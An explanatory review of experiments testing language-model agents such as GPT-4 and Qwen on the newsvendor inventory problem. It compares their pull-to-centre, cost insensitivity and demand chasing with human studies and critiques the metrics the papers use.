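# Decision biases of language-model agents under uncertainty: framing, pull-to-centre, and what reflection and information sharing change

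## The ordering problem, the best answer, and what people do

A decision bias is a tendency to miss the best available choice in a consistent direction rather than at random. Psychologists and economists have catalogued such biases in people for half a century. More recently, researchers have looked for them in large language models, the text-generating programs behind products such as ChatGPT, often by giving the models tasks already used in laboratory experiments with people.

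Many of those tasks concern inventory. A shop must choose how much to stock before it knows how much customers will want, and the next week it must choose again after seeing one more outcome. A short calculation gives the best order, and a quarter-century of experiments shows what people order instead, so researchers can compare a model's orders with both.

Four departures from the best answer recur in this work. Orders are too close to average demand. They follow the latest outcome even when it carries no information about the next one. Choices change when the same outcomes are presented as losses rather than gains. Swings in orders also grow at each stage of a supply chain, as they do in the Beer Game, a classroom simulation. Most of the experiments used models from 2023 to 2025, which newer ones have since overtaken, so each result has been shown only for the model tested until someone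 repeats the experiment on others.

### The agent and its task

In these experiments, an LLM agent is a language model that repeatedly receives a state and a history as text and replies with an action. In *AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025), a set of inventory tests for such agents, a program describes the situation in words, adds a record of what the model saw and did in recent rounds, and asks for the next order. The model answers in ordinary language, and the program works out the result and writes it into the next prompt. The model itself does not change between rounds, so it can learn from experience only by reading the record.

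Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025) print their prompt in *Large Language Newsvendor*. They tell the model that it sells "wodgets" at 12 francs each, that each costs 3 francs, that leftovers are worth nothing, and that demand is equally likely to take any value from 1 to 300. They ask it to maximise cumulative profit over 15 rounds and to give its reasoning with each order. From the second round on, the model also sees the previous round's results. In their sample feedback, the model had ordered 185 units, demand was 210, and the profit was 1,665 francs.

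Liu and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o and Meta's much smaller LLaMA-8B. All of these are conversational models, which developers have trained to follow instructions and reply directly. A reasoning model has had further training in working through a problem at length before it answers; OpenAI's o1, from 2024, was an early example. Some later models can run either way, and with the thinking step switched off they count as conversational. (Asking GPT-4 to explain its order doesn't make it a reasoning model. The difference is in the training.)

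### The best order

The wodget task is an instance of the newsvendor problem, in which a seller must choose one order quantity before knowing demand, and both leftover stock and missed sales cost money. The problem is named after the newspaper seller, who buys papers in the morning and cannot sell leftover copies the next day.

Call the price p, the unit cost c and the order q, and suppose leftovers are worthless. Write F(q) for the probability that demand turns out to be q or less. Now consider adding one more unit to the order. With probability 1 − F(q) a customer wants it, and it earns p − c. With probability F(q) nobody does, and it loses c. The extra unit is worth buying as long as

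(1 − F(q)) × (p − c) > F(q) × c.

As the order grows, the left side shrinks and the right side rises. The best order q* is where they meet, which rearranges to

F(q*) = (p − c)/p.

The right-hand side, called the critical ratio, is the unit cost of ordering too little (the lost margin, p − c) divided by the sum of that cost and the unit cost of ordering too much (here c). If the seller can salvage leftovers for s each, the cost of ordering too much falls to c − s and the denominator becomes p − s. The best order is the demand quantile at this ratio.

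With a price of 12 and a cost of 3, the ratio is 9/12, or 75%, and the best order is about 225, since demand is at or below 225 three times in four. At 225, the next unit has a 25% chance of earning 9 francs and a 75% chance of losing 3, so the expected gain and loss cancel. If the cost rises to 9, the ratio drops to 25% and the best order is about 75. Average demand is about 150 in both cases, so a buyer who orders the average orders about 75 units too few of the high-margin product and about 75 too many of the low-margin one.

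Those two errors lose the same amount in francs but very different shares of profit. With these numbers, an order that misses the best one by x units reduces expected profit by about x²/50 francs per round at either unit cost, so missing by 75 loses about 112 francs. At a unit cost of 3, the best order earns a little over 1,000 francs a round on average, and the miss loses about 11% of that. At a unit cost of 9, the best order earns only about 112 francs, so the miss loses all of the expected profit.

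Even the best order nearly always turns out to be too high or too low once demand is known. The model that ordered 185 and met a demand of 210 would have earned more by ordering 210. But each round's demand is independent of the last, so seeing 210 gives the model no information about the next round beyond what was already in the prompt.

### Risk preferences and wording

In this literature, "rational" means only choosing the order with the highest expected profit, the average over many repetitions. At a cost of 3, ordering 225 units loses money whenever demand is 56 or below, which happens about 19% of the time. Ordering 150 cuts that chance to about 12%, so someone who dislikes risk may reasonably choose the smaller order even though its average profit is lower.

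This would make the biases very hard to identify from one product alone. *Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem with a Known Demand Distribution* (Schweitzer and Cachon, 2000), which began the experimental work, addressed this by working out how each preference that might affect an order would change it. Buyers who are risk-averse or hate waste order less than the profit-maximising quantity at both high and low margins. Buyers who are risk-seeking or can't bear to turn customers away order more at both. None of these preferences alone produces orders that are too low when margins are high and too high when margins are low. A mixture could, but only if risk aversion dominated for the high-margin product and reluctance to turn customers away dominated for the low-margin one.

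It is even harder to defend a language model's cautious orders as a matter of taste, at least under a prompt like the one Liu and colleagues wrote, which tells the model to maximise profit. A model that orders cautiously under that instruction has not followed it, whether or not models can have preferences.

A risk preference becomes an error when it flips with the description of the problem. In the standard demonstration, published in 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group could save 200 people for certain, or take a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving none; 72% took the certain option. A second group saw the same options described as deaths. Either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds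 chance that 600 would. Only 22% took the certain option. This is a framing effect, a change of choice caused by describing the same outcomes as gains or as losses.

Kahneman and Tversky explained this with prospect theory, which they had set out in 1979. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point rather than by where they end up overall, and they become less sensitive to changes further from that point. The second hundred lives saved feels like less than the first, so people prefer a sure gain to a gamble with the same average. The second hundred deaths also adds less than the first, so they prefer a gamble to a sure loss with the same average. Losses also weigh more than gains of equal size.

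The effect is real in people but smaller than the original percentages suggest. Anton Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis of 136 papers on risky choices found an average difference of 0.31 standard deviations between the two wordings. In 2018, Kühberger and Alexander Steiger re-analysed the same data, correcting for journals' tendency to publish significant results, and got 0.52. For the 600-lives problem itself, the Many Labs replication project reported about 0.6 in 2014, roughly half the effect in the original data. A model that switched its answer every time the wording changed would be far more susceptible than people are.

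### What people order

Schweitzer and Cachon gave the wodget task to 34 MBA students at Duke University and had usable data from 33. Each student made 15 decisions at a cost of 3 and 15 at a cost of 9. Before ordering, they could look up the profit distribution, break-even point and chance of running out for any quantity, and after each round they saw demand and profit. On average they ordered 177 units at the lower cost, where 225 was best, and 134 at the higher cost, where 75 was best. Ordering between average demand and the best quantity in this way is called pull-to-centre.

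The students did respond to the margin. They just didn't respond nearly enough: on average they went 36% of the way from average demand to the best order for the high-margin product and 21% of the way for the low-margin one. Schweitzer and Cachon put the damage at 5% of expected profit in the first case and 61% in the second. (The profits they print for the best orders, 675 and 75 francs, are about two-thirds of what the formula gives, but the percentages hold up.)

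Prospect theory could explain the pattern in the first experiment, because orders there could end in a profit or a loss, and the theory then allows deviations in either direction. So Schweitzer and Cachon ran a second experiment with 44 students, some of whom faced demand between 901 and 1,200, where even the worst combination of order and demand makes money. If the reference point is the buyer's current wealth, every outcome is then a gain, so buyers should be risk-averse and order too little of both products. Instead, they again ordered too little of one product (1,093, where 1,125 was best) and too much of the other (1,022, where 975 was best). This is good evidence against the simplest version of the theory, but not against every version. Xiaoyang Long and Javad Nasiry argued in 2015 that prospect theory does fit newsvendor orders under a different reference point.

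The year before, all 44 students had attended a two-hour class on the newsvendor problem that explained the best order, but the class made no visible difference to the result.

The finding has replicated well. Davis and Flicker (2023), in *Replication Report for “Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem”*, describe a preregistered 2021 replication with 40 people at Cornell and 40 at the University of Texas at Dallas. It used the original instructions and nearly the same demand draws.

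| Experiment, demand 1 to 300 | People | Mean order at cost 3 (best: 225) | Mean order at cost 9 (best: 75) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schweitzer and Cachon, first experiment | 33 | 177 | 134 |
| Schweitzer and Cachon, second experiment | 20 | 187 | 142 |
| Davis and Flicker, Cornell | 40 | 196 | 131 |
| Davis and Flicker, Dallas | 40 | 178 | 135 |

Other teams found the same pull under different conditions. *Newsvendor “Pull-to-Center” Effect* (Bostian, Holt and Smith, 2008) found it when payoffs were doubled and, in a separate design, when people ordered less often. *Managers and Students as Newsvendors* (Bolton, Ockenfels and Thonemann, 2012) found broadly the same bias in experienced procurement managers as in students, and the managers made no better use of information or training. *Revisiting the Causes of the Pull-to-Centre Effect* (Yang and Cai, 2022) found it in China, though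 the centre there may have been the average of the demands people had seen rather than the stated mean. *A Meta‐Analysis of Newsvendor Experiments* (Zhang and Siemsen, 2019) pooled 24 papers and found the effect very stable.

Experiments disagree about which product shows the stronger pull to centre. Schweitzer and Cachon's students strayed further from the best order on the low-margin product, but several later experiments found the larger error on the high-margin one. Zhang and Siemsen traced the disagreement to design choices, such as how likely losses are, how the experimenter presents the cost of missed sales, and whether participants have a decision aid. Whether a model is "more biased than people" at a particular margin therefore depends partly on the design of the human experiment it is compared with.

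### Why the pull occurs

Researchers have not settled the cause, and the candidates matter for language models because some of them need no human psychology at all.

Schweitzer and Cachon favoured two explanations but could not distinguish between them with their data. The first is that people dislike the mismatch between order and demand for its own sake, and order closer to the middle to keep it small. The second is that they anchor on average demand and adjust too little. Bostian, Holt and Smith built a learning model in which buyers give too much weight to recent demand. In the running example, when the best order is 75, demand exceeds it in three rounds out of four, so a buyer who moves toward the latest demand usually orders more than 75. The same habit usually leads the buyer to order less than 225 when that is the best order.

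Random errors would also produce a pull toward the centre. Ockenfels and Selten (2013), in *Impulse Balance in the Newsvendor Game*, discuss a model by Xuanming Su in which buyers choose better orders more often than worse ones, but not reliably. If orders can range from 0 to 300 and the best order is 225, there is more room to err below it than above it, so random errors move the average toward the centre. A language model that samples its replies with some randomness could show a mild pull for that reason alone.

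Ockenfels and Selten's own account is more specific. After each round the buyer feels an impulse to have ordered more or less, in proportion to the profit forgone, with outright losses counting twice. Orders settle where the two impulses balance on average. If x is the order as a share of maximum demand, that happens when

(p − c)(1 − x)² = cx² + c²x²/p.

In an experiment with 340 people, 200 rounds each and 11 cost levels, this equation predicted average orders better than profit maximisation did, and better than the best-fitting version of Su's noise model. It fits the original data less well. For the wodget task, it gives orders of about 182 and 91, while Duke students chose 177 and 134.

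People's particular feelings about stock now look less likely to explain the pull to the centre. Brokesova, Deck and Peliova (2022), in *Pull-to-center is not just for newsvendors*, rebuilt the problem without stock. In their alternative game, a seller sets a price and pays a penalty if it exceeds a hidden threshold. They chose the numbers so that every price has exactly the same payoffs as some newsvendor order. On a scale from 0 to 100, newsvendors averaged 54 and price-setters 52 when the best choice was 75. When the best choice was 25, they averaged 43 and 41. The pull seems to come from the structure of the gamble.

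### Individuals and experience

Individuals can order quite differently from the group average of 54. Brokesova and colleagues analysed 104 participants individually, each over 100 rounds. Of these, 66 averaged between the mean and the best choice, which is pull-to-centre proper. Another 31 were on the wrong side of the mean, ordering below it when they should have ordered above it, or the reverse. Three overshot the best choice, and four were statistically indistinguishable from it. *Newsvendor pull-to-center reconsidered* (Lau, Hasija and Bearden, 2014) had already argued that the pull appears in the aggregate but describes individuals poorly. So a single model that lands on the wrong side of the mean is doing what nearly a third of these participants did, even though no human average in the table above falls there.

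People improve slowly with practice, at least in the usual kind of experiment. The Duke students' average orders showed no significant change across rounds. Davis and Flicker report that Bolton and Katok (2008), in *Learning-by-Doing in the Newsvendor Problem*, tried to help people learn from experience by extending the game to 100 rounds, cutting the choice to three quantities, showing what every option would have earned, and making people commit to an order for ten rounds at a time. The pull towards the centre persisted throughout. Brokesova and colleagues did detect learning over their 100 rounds, but orders moved by about 7 units from a start near 50 when the best order was 75, and by about 3 units when it was 25.

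In *Experience Minimizes the Pull-to-Center Effect in Newsvendor Decisions* (2025), the same three researchers gave people much more feedback, letting them set an order and watch demand play out against it almost continuously. Results arrived every few seconds, for hundreds of outcomes in a short sitting, according to *Why We Get Inventory Wrong and How to Get It Right*, a news item from the Culverhouse College of Business at Deck's university. The pull shrank greatly and perhaps vanished, and some of the learning carried over to the ordinary slow version of the task. Seeing one order tested many times helped more than being free to try many different orders.

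This is roughly what one would expect if single outcomes mislead buyers. One lucky round can make a bad order look good, and a buyer has to order the same quantity for many rounds before the luck averages out. LLM agents have mostly not had that many rounds. Liu and colleagues gave their models 15 rounds per condition, and Zhao and colleagues gave theirs 20 in the newsvendor task, so the slow human experiments are the fairer comparison. The models may start with an advantage over the Duke students, because the newsvendor formula is in many textbooks.

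## How far models' orders are pulled toward average demand

In most experiments so far, the models either did not use the formula for the best order or did not stick to its answer. When Liu and colleagues ran GPT-4 without the formula in its prompt, it ordered an average of 182 units of the high-margin wodget and 175 of the low-margin one. The best orders were 225 and 75.

Liu and colleagues treat this as a stronger form of the human bias, because GPT-4's error on the low-margin product was 70% larger than the Duke students'. But GPT-4 may just have been ordering a bit more than average demand whatever the product cost. When the unit cost tripled from 3 francs to 9, GPT-4 cut its order by only 7 units. The students cut theirs by 43, while the optimal order fell by 150.

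### The anchor factor

Zhao and colleagues measure the pull with an anchor factor, α, which they take from Bolton and Katok's work on human buyers. The idea is that a buyer starts from average demand μ and then moves part of the way to the best order q*:

q = μ + (1 − α)(q* − μ).

Solving for α gives

α = 1 − (q − μ)/(q* − μ).

A buyer with a factor of 0 orders the best quantity, and one with a factor of 1 orders the average demand. A factor between 0 and 1 indicates pull-to-centre. A factor above 1 means the order is on the opposite side of average demand from the best quantity, and a negative factor means the buyer overshot the best quantity.

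The Duke students moved 36% of the way from average demand to the best order for the high-margin product and 21% for the low-margin one, giving factors of 0.64 and 0.79. For the high-margin product, GPT-4 moved 32 of the 75 units toward the best order, giving a factor of 0.57, slightly better than the students'. For the low-margin product, it moved 25 units away from the best order, giving a factor of about 1.3.

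(Liu and colleagues use a "mean adjustment score", which is 1 − α. They print its formula upside down, with the distance to the best order on top, but the scores in their table come from the correct version. The students' score of 0.36 for the high-margin product is 27/75, the units they moved divided by the units they should have moved. The formula as printed would give 2.8.)

The anchor factor is misleading when it is calculated for only one product. A buyer who ignores the cost and orders 180 units of everything has a factor of 0.6 on the high-margin product and 1.4 on the low-margin one. Anyone who saw only the 0.6 would conclude that the buyer was adjusting about as well as a Duke student.

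Averaging the factors for the two products cancels out a general tendency to order high or low. In the wodget task, this average equals 1 − gap/150, where the gap is the difference between the two orders. The gap measures how much the buyer responds to cost, and the midpoint of the two orders shows whether the buyer tends to order high or low. GPT-4 has an average factor of 0.95 and a midpoint of 179, compared with about 0.71 and 155 for the students.

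### How little the cost changes the order

GPT-4's 7-unit gap comes from Liu and colleagues' Experiment 1. They gave each model 15 rounds per product and repeated this 10 times with different demand sequences, switching which product came first. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's replies, to 1.0. In Experiment 2, they repeated this with the formula in the prompt. With only 10 repetitions and no standard errors in the table of orders, a gap of 7 units might not be distinguishable from zero.

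Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) also got nearly the same result from GPT-4. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, they re-ran nine published operations-management experiments with language models in place of human participants. For the wodget task, they simulated 40 participants per model, each playing 15 rounds at each cost. They kept the original instructions as far as possible, gave the model the role of a profit-maximising manager, showed it the history of earlier rounds and capped replies at 300 words. They tested 11 conversational models and left any optional reasoning mode off.

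The table has the average orders from both teams, with the anchor factors worked out from them.

| Buyer | Source | Order at cost 3 | Order at cost 9 | Gap | Anchor factors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best order | formula | 225 | 75 | 150 | 0 and 0 |
| Duke students | Schweitzer and Cachon | 177 | 134 | 43 | 0.64 and 0.79 |
| GPT-4 | Liu and colleagues | 182 | 175 | 7 | 0.57 and 1.34 |
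| GPT-4o | Liu and colleagues | 176 | 169 | 7 | 0.65 and 1.25 |
| LLaMA-8B | Liu and colleagues | 148 | 158 | −11 | 1.03 and 1.11 |
| GPT-4 | Zhang and colleagues | 184 | 171 | 13 | 0.55 and 1.28 |
| Qwen-72B | Zhang and colleagues | 175 | 150 | 26 | 0.66 and 1.00 |
| LLaMA-70B | Zhang and colleagues | 164 | 150 | 14 | 0.82 and 1.00 |
| Qwen-32B | Zhang and colleagues | 150 | 146 | 4 | 1.00 and 0.95 |
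| GPT-3.5 | Zhang and colleagues | 147 | 144 | 3 | 1.04 and 0.93 |
| GPT-4o mini | Zhang and colleagues | 117 | 110 | 7 | 1.44 and 0.47 |

No model in the table responds to the cost as much as the students did. Qwen-72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, comes closest, with a gap a bit over half as large as theirs. The smaller Qwen-32B barely responds. Model size could explain the difference, but this is only one pair of models. LLaMA-8B's gap has the wrong sign because it ordered more of the product it should have ordered less of.

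GPT-4 orders well above average demand on both products, while GPT-4o mini orders well below it on both. GPT-4o mini therefore has the best low-margin factor in the table, 0.47, and the worst high-margin one, 1.44. Its low-margin order is closer to 75 because it orders small quantities of both products, so the 0.47 is not evidence of good judgement about low-margin goods.

"Pull-to-centre" describes most of these rows poorly. The Duke students correctly ordered above average demand for the high-margin product and below it for the low-margin one. GPT-4 and GPT-4o ordered above the average for both, as a buyer would who picked one high number and kept to it. Qwen-72B and LLaMA-70B matched the human pattern for the high-margin product but ordered almost exactly the average for the low-margin one.

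Zhang and colleagues nevertheless count nine of their 11 models as reproducing the human result. Following the original hypothesis, they require average orders to be significantly below 225 for the high-margin product and significantly above 75 for the low-margin one. Qwen-14B failed the first condition and LLaMA-3B the second. A buyer who ordered 150 every time would also pass, so the test can't distinguish people's partial response to cost from no response.

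GPT-4's orders also varied little when the shape of demand changed. Liu and colleagues ran Experiment 1 with a uniform distribution, where every quantity is equally likely, a bell-shaped one, and a lognormal one, which has a longer tail on the right. Average demand stayed near 150 in all three, but the best orders for the two costs were closer to it under the bell shape (184 and 117) and the lognormal (165 and 135) than under the uniform. Across all shapes and costs, GPT-4's average order ranged from 163.5 to 182, while the best order ranged from 75 to 225.

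This makes GPT-4's orders for the high-margin product look excellent. It ordered 181 units under bell-shaped demand, where 184 was best, and 168 under lognormal demand, where 165 was best. Liu and colleagues take the slight overshoot in the second case as a sign that skewed demand can reverse the bias. A simpler explanation is that the best order moved close to what GPT-4 was already ordering. That did not happen for the low-margin product, and GPT-4 still ordered 59 units too many under bell-shaped demand and 28 too many under lognormal demand.

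GPT-4o may be a partial exception. Liu and colleagues report that it ordered 166 and 139 under lognormal demand, very close to the optimal orders of 165 and 135. But the 139 may be a misprint, because the adjustment scores they give for the same condition imply an average of about 149.

In the Zhang team's other inventory task, by contrast, the best order is average demand, 10.5. The price is 2 dollars, the cost is 1 dollar and demand is the sum of three dice, so the critical ratio is one half. Zhang and colleagues report average orders for five models under two payment schedules, and nine of the ten averages are within 1.5 units of the best order. They remark that models in their single-player experiments seem, on average, more rational than people. In this task, a habit of ordering near average demand would give the same impression.

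### What the orders earn

Ordering average demand reduces expected profit on the low-margin product to about zero, and several of these models did worse. The best order earns about 112 francs a round, and an order x units away from it earns about x²/50 francs less. GPT-4's average order in Liu and colleagues' experiment was 175, which is 100 units too high and gives up about 200 francs, so GPT-4 loses about 88 francs a round that it could have avoided losing by ordering nothing. GPT-4o's average implies a loss of about 64 francs and LLaMA-8B's a loss of about 27, while the students' average of 134 earns about 43. These figures assume that each buyer orders its average every time. Actual expected profits were lower, because any variation around the average reduces them.

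On the high-margin product, GPT-4 gave up less than 4% of the best expected profit, and the students gave up a little more. Across both products, GPT-4 earns about 888 francs per pair of rounds, compared with about 1,009 for the students and 1,125 for the best buyer. GPT-4 would earn slightly more, 900 francs, by ignoring price and cost and ordering 150 units of everything.

The comparison depends on the margins, of course. A shop that sold only high-margin goods would find GPT-4's orders perfectly serviceable.

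### Results from the high-margin product alone

The AIM-Bench results are harder to interpret for this reason. Zhao and colleagues ran five models for 20 rounds each and reported anchor factors for a high-margin product with a unit cost of $3. They worded the goal in two ways, one about profit and one about cost, so some models have two factors.

GPT-4o had factors of 1 and 0.925, so it ordered almost exactly average demand. Qwen-2.5-72B had 0.7 and 0.74, close to the 0.66 implied by the Zhang team's figures for the same model. GPT-4.1, a conversational model, had 0.405, and DeepSeek-V3 had 1.375. Gemini-2.5-flash-lite, a small model, showed no anchoring. In the wodget task, these factors would correspond to orders of about 195 for GPT-4.1, 122 for DeepSeek-V3 and 225 for Gemini-2.5-flash-lite.

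There is no low-margin figure for comparison, so GPT-4.1's 0.405 could come from a real response to the cost or from a general tendency to place large orders. GPT-4 would also have looked fairly good on this test. Gemini's result is more convincing evidence of a real response, because a constant tendency to order more would be unlikely to produce the best quantity by chance.

DeepSeek-V3's factor of 1.375 doesn't fit the theory behind the measure. Zhao and colleagues describe the bias as anchoring on average demand and then adjusting too little, which can't produce a factor above 1. DeepSeek-V3 ordered less than average demand for a product when it should have ordered more, so something else pushed its orders down.

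In another AIM-Bench task, unsold stock carries over to the next period and delivery times are unpredictable. DeepSeek-V3 ran out of stock in 54% of periods, while Qwen-2.5-72B ran out in 26% and held four times as much stock relative to demand. These results would make sense if DeepSeek-V3 simply leans toward small orders. Inventory costs in this task also loosely followed the anchor factors. GPT-4.1 had the lowest cost of the five models, Gemini-2.5-flash-lite the second lowest and GPT-4o the highest.

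### The same model with a different prompt

GPT-4o ordered about 150 in one study and about 176 in another, when the best order was 225. In a third study, it ordered close to the best quantity without any help.

*Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha, 2025) tests whether models reproduce the variability of human decisions, first in an auction and then in the newsvendor problem. The researchers created 40 agents from each of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, giving each agent the age, gender, race and field of study of a real participant. Each agent made 30 ordering decisions, with demand uniform between 0 and 300. With no further guidance, all three models placed tightly clustered orders near the optimum, while people's orders varied widely from round to round. The paper shows this in graphs and gives no average error, so the result can't be converted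 into an anchor factor.

The choice of model can't explain the disagreement, because all three studies used GPT-4o. The teams may have used different versions, though, since OpenAI updated GPT-4o several times and Zhao and colleagues name the November 2024 release. The prompts also differed in ways that seem likely to matter.

In Feng and colleagues' newsvendor task, price and cost changed from round to round. The round-by-round prompt they print contains the round number, price and cost but no earlier orders or demands, and with so little else there, the margin is hard to overlook. In Liu and colleagues' prompt, price and cost stayed the same for 15 rounds while the previous order, the latest demand and the profits kept changing.

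The instructions differed too. Feng and colleagues asked for an integer between 0 and 300, which gives the model the upper limit it has to multiply by the critical ratio. Liu and colleagues asked for a detailed explanation and advised the model to "consider the costs of ordering too much and ordering too little", which is sound advice but also encourages a compromise between the two.

When the price is about twice the cost, the best order is about average demand, so a buyer whose orders are pulled toward that average makes almost no error. A buyer may therefore seem to perform better across a mixture of margins than at the two fairly extreme margins in the wodget task, even if it behaves the same way in both.

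Nobody has changed these features one at a time, so we don't know how much each one contributes. The missing history seems the most interesting candidate. In the auction task of the same paper, Feng and colleagues showed agents 30 rounds of a person's decisions and told some of them to use the record only as a reference while maximising profit. Those agents still set prices much closer to the person's than agents that had seen no record. If a person's record can influence a model that has been told to reason independently, the model's own past orders may well do so too.

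Feng and colleagues also tried risk-framed instructions. Agents ordered more in the risk-seeking condition and less in the risk-averse condition. This is weaker evidence about risk attitudes than it seems, because the instructions told the model that it preferred to "over-order" or "under-order". But it shows that one sentence in the prompt can shift a model's orders up or down, so small differences in wording between studies could plausibly produce some of the biases in the table.

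None of these newsvendor experiments used a model newer than 2025. The closest tests of later models use *InventoryBench*, a more complicated set of 1,320 ordering problems that run over many periods, some with delivery delays. *SabreAgent* (2026) reports results on it for GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, and *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) compares standard inventory rules, models that order alone, and combinations of the two. Scores on such a task depend on forecasting, timing and order size, so a low score could have causes other than a pull toward average demand. The anchor factors of current models therefore remain unmeasured.

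### Possible causes

Several of the explanations for people's orders fit the models badly.

Random error is one possible explanation for the pull toward average demand, but it can pull the average order toward the centre only if individual orders are widely scattered. Zhang and colleagues found that, for the high-margin product, orders from DeepSeek-V3, Qwen-72B, LLaMA-70B and GPT-4 bunched on a few values, while people's orders spread over a wide range. Random error also doesn't explain why GPT-4 orders well above 150 when the best order is 75.

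Imitation of people is more plausible, since models learn from human writing and the Duke experiment is famous in its field. Liu and colleagues include a similar mechanism, "corpus-based heuristics", among those they propose. Imitation would explain GPT-4's orders only for the high-margin product, where its 182 is close to the students' 177. For the low-margin product, its 175 is far above their 134.

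Zhao and colleagues suggest that models match statistical patterns rather than reason, so a number that often appears alongside the answer, such as the mean, pulls the answer toward it. This might be true, but they don't test it, and by itself it doesn't explain why Gemini-2.5-flash-lite didn't show this pull.

Liu and colleagues also looked at the reasons the models gave, and "balance" was a dominant theme. The models stressed the danger of the less expensive error for each product, which was excess stock for the high-margin product and missed sales for the low-margin one. After seeing high demand, GPT-4o once ordered 230 units of the low-margin product and described this as balancing profit against inventory risk. Some replies gave the correct best order but then chose a different one. LLaMA-8B sometimes got the arithmetic wrong instead, and in one reply it multiplied average demand by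 0.25 to get an order of about 38 for the high-margin product.

These explanations are suggestive, but a model's stated reason may not be what produced its order. The word "balance" is also unsurprising in a reply to a prompt that asks the model to consider both costs.

Liu and colleagues tried to determine whether the models were being cautious about risk with Experiment 3, which moved demand to between 901 and 1,200, as Schweitzer and Cachon had done with their students. This change removes the possibility of losses but not the risk, although Liu and colleagues call it a risk-neutral environment. At a cost of 3, an order of 901 earns 8,109 francs for certain, while an order of 1,125 earns anything from 7,437 to 10,125, so a cautious buyer would still order less than the best quantity.

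The bigger problem is that the prompt in Experiment 3 also included the formula, unlike the one in Experiment 1. With uniform demand, the orders were as follows.

| Buyer | Order at cost 3 (best: 1,125) | Order at cost 9 (best: 975) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 1,112 | 980 |
| GPT-4o | 1,126 | 976 |
| LLaMA-8B | 1,002 | 1,001 |

GPT-4's errors shrank from 43 and 100 units to 13 and 5, and GPT-4o's nearly disappeared. Either the formula or the absence of losses could have caused this. Some error remains even though no outcome loses money, but a cautious buyer would also show some error here, so this doesn't establish Liu and colleagues' conclusion that the bias must come from how the models process information and not from attitudes to risk. To separate the effect of the formula from that of removing losses, they would need a run with high demand and no formula. Comparing Experiments 2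 and 3 would also help, since both supply the formula, but for Experiment 2 they report how errors changed over the rounds and not the average orders.

The formula seems the likelier cause of the improvement. It tells the model how to turn the margin into a quantity, which is the step missing from Experiment 1, where the orders hardly depended on the margin. LLaMA-8B, which often failed to apply the formula, got no such benefit. It ordered about 1,000 units of both products, and its error at the lower cost grew from 77 units to 123. (Liu and colleagues give this as 11% of the best order, which sounds small only because the quantities are now so large.)

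The same confusion affects their most striking claim, a "paradox of intelligence" in which the sophisticated GPT-4 overthinks the problem while the more efficient GPT-4o orders almost perfectly. GPT-4o was near-optimal when it had the formula, but without it, both models had a gap of 7 units between the two products and lost money on the low-margin one. A fairer summary is that GPT-4o followed a formula more faithfully. It's also unclear why GPT-4 should count as the more intelligent model, since GPT-4o is newer.

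The model's own previous order may also act as an anchor. Zhang and colleagues used a second model to grade LLaMA-70B's written reasoning for "freezing", which means justifying a repeat of the same order by uncertainty or caution. In the wodget task, simulated participants who froze more had average orders further from the human average. This is a correlation, and it concerns distance from people's orders rather than from the best order, but it is consistent with the idea that an early guess can persist.

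Liu and colleagues' data show the same pattern. Their adjustment scores are split by which product came first and can be converted back into orders. GPT-4o ordered about 180 units when it started with the high-margin product and about 158 when it started with the low-margin one, so it responded to cost, but only about half as much as the students did. That response disappeared after the switch to the other product. GPT-4o then ordered about 179 units of the low-margin product and about 172 of the high-margin one, in each case closer to its earlier orders than to the optimal order at the new cost.

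## How models react to the latest outcome

GPT-4o stayed close to its earlier orders when the cost changed, but it rarely placed exactly the same order twice in a row. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 and LLaMA-8B also rarely repeated an order exactly. Many of the changes moved the order toward the latest demand, which is demand chasing if that demand doesn't help predict the next one.

In the wodget task, the latest demand gives no information about the next one, because the draws are independent and the prompt states the distribution. The best order for the high-margin product is therefore 225 whether the last demand was 10 or 290.

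Chasing costs money because it makes orders vary. By the x²/50 approximation used earlier, a buyer whose orders have a standard deviation of s loses about s²/50 francs a round more than one who orders the same average amount every time. A buyer who always orders what customers wanted last round loses about 150 francs a round to this variation. On the low-margin product, the buyer loses another 112 francs a round because the average order is 150, which turns an expected profit of 112 francs into a loss of 150.

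An agent that chases demand less strongly might move its order 30% of the way toward the last demand each round. The variation in its orders then costs only about 26 francs, but its average order still settles at 150, so it loses the same 112 francs as before. Chasing alone therefore can't explain GPT-4's orders, which averaged 182 and 175. Something else must have kept them above 150.

### Two ways to measure chasing

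Liu and colleagues count how often orders move toward or away from the previous round's demand. An order moves toward it if the change in the order, q(t) − q(t−1), has the same sign as the previous error, d(t−1) − q(t−1), where q is the order and d is demand. Zhao and colleagues instead use the correlation between each order and the previous round's demand. If demand is independent across rounds, this correlation should be about zero for a buyer who ignores the last outcome and positive for one who chases it.

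Counting how often orders move toward the last demand can make a buyer appear to chase demand when it does not. Suppose a buyer ignores all past outcomes and draws each order at random from the same distribution as demand. The previous order, the last demand and the new order are then three independent draws. The order moves toward the last demand unless the previous order lies between the other two values, which happens one third of the time because each draw is equally likely to be in the middle. So two thirds of this buyer's changes go toward the last demand.

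The chance figure is lower for a buyer whose orders vary less. If orders are spread evenly over a fraction w of the demand range, it is 1/2 + w/6, or about 56% for orders that cover a third of the range. The chance figure also rises with the size of the previous error. For the fully random buyer, 53% of changes go toward demand after the smallest quarter of errors and 83% after the largest quarter. A large error usually means that the previous order was near one end of the range and demand was on the side toward the middle, so almost any new order moves toward demand.

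Schweitzer and Cachon counted 924 decisions by Duke students, of which 594 repeated the previous order, 228 moved toward the last demand and 102 moved away from it. So 69% of the changes were toward demand, close to the two thirds expected from a buyer who orders at random. That benchmark isn't exact for the students, because they repeated orders far more often than a random buyer would. Schweitzer and Cachon saw some evidence that the students chased demand but thought the effect was small.

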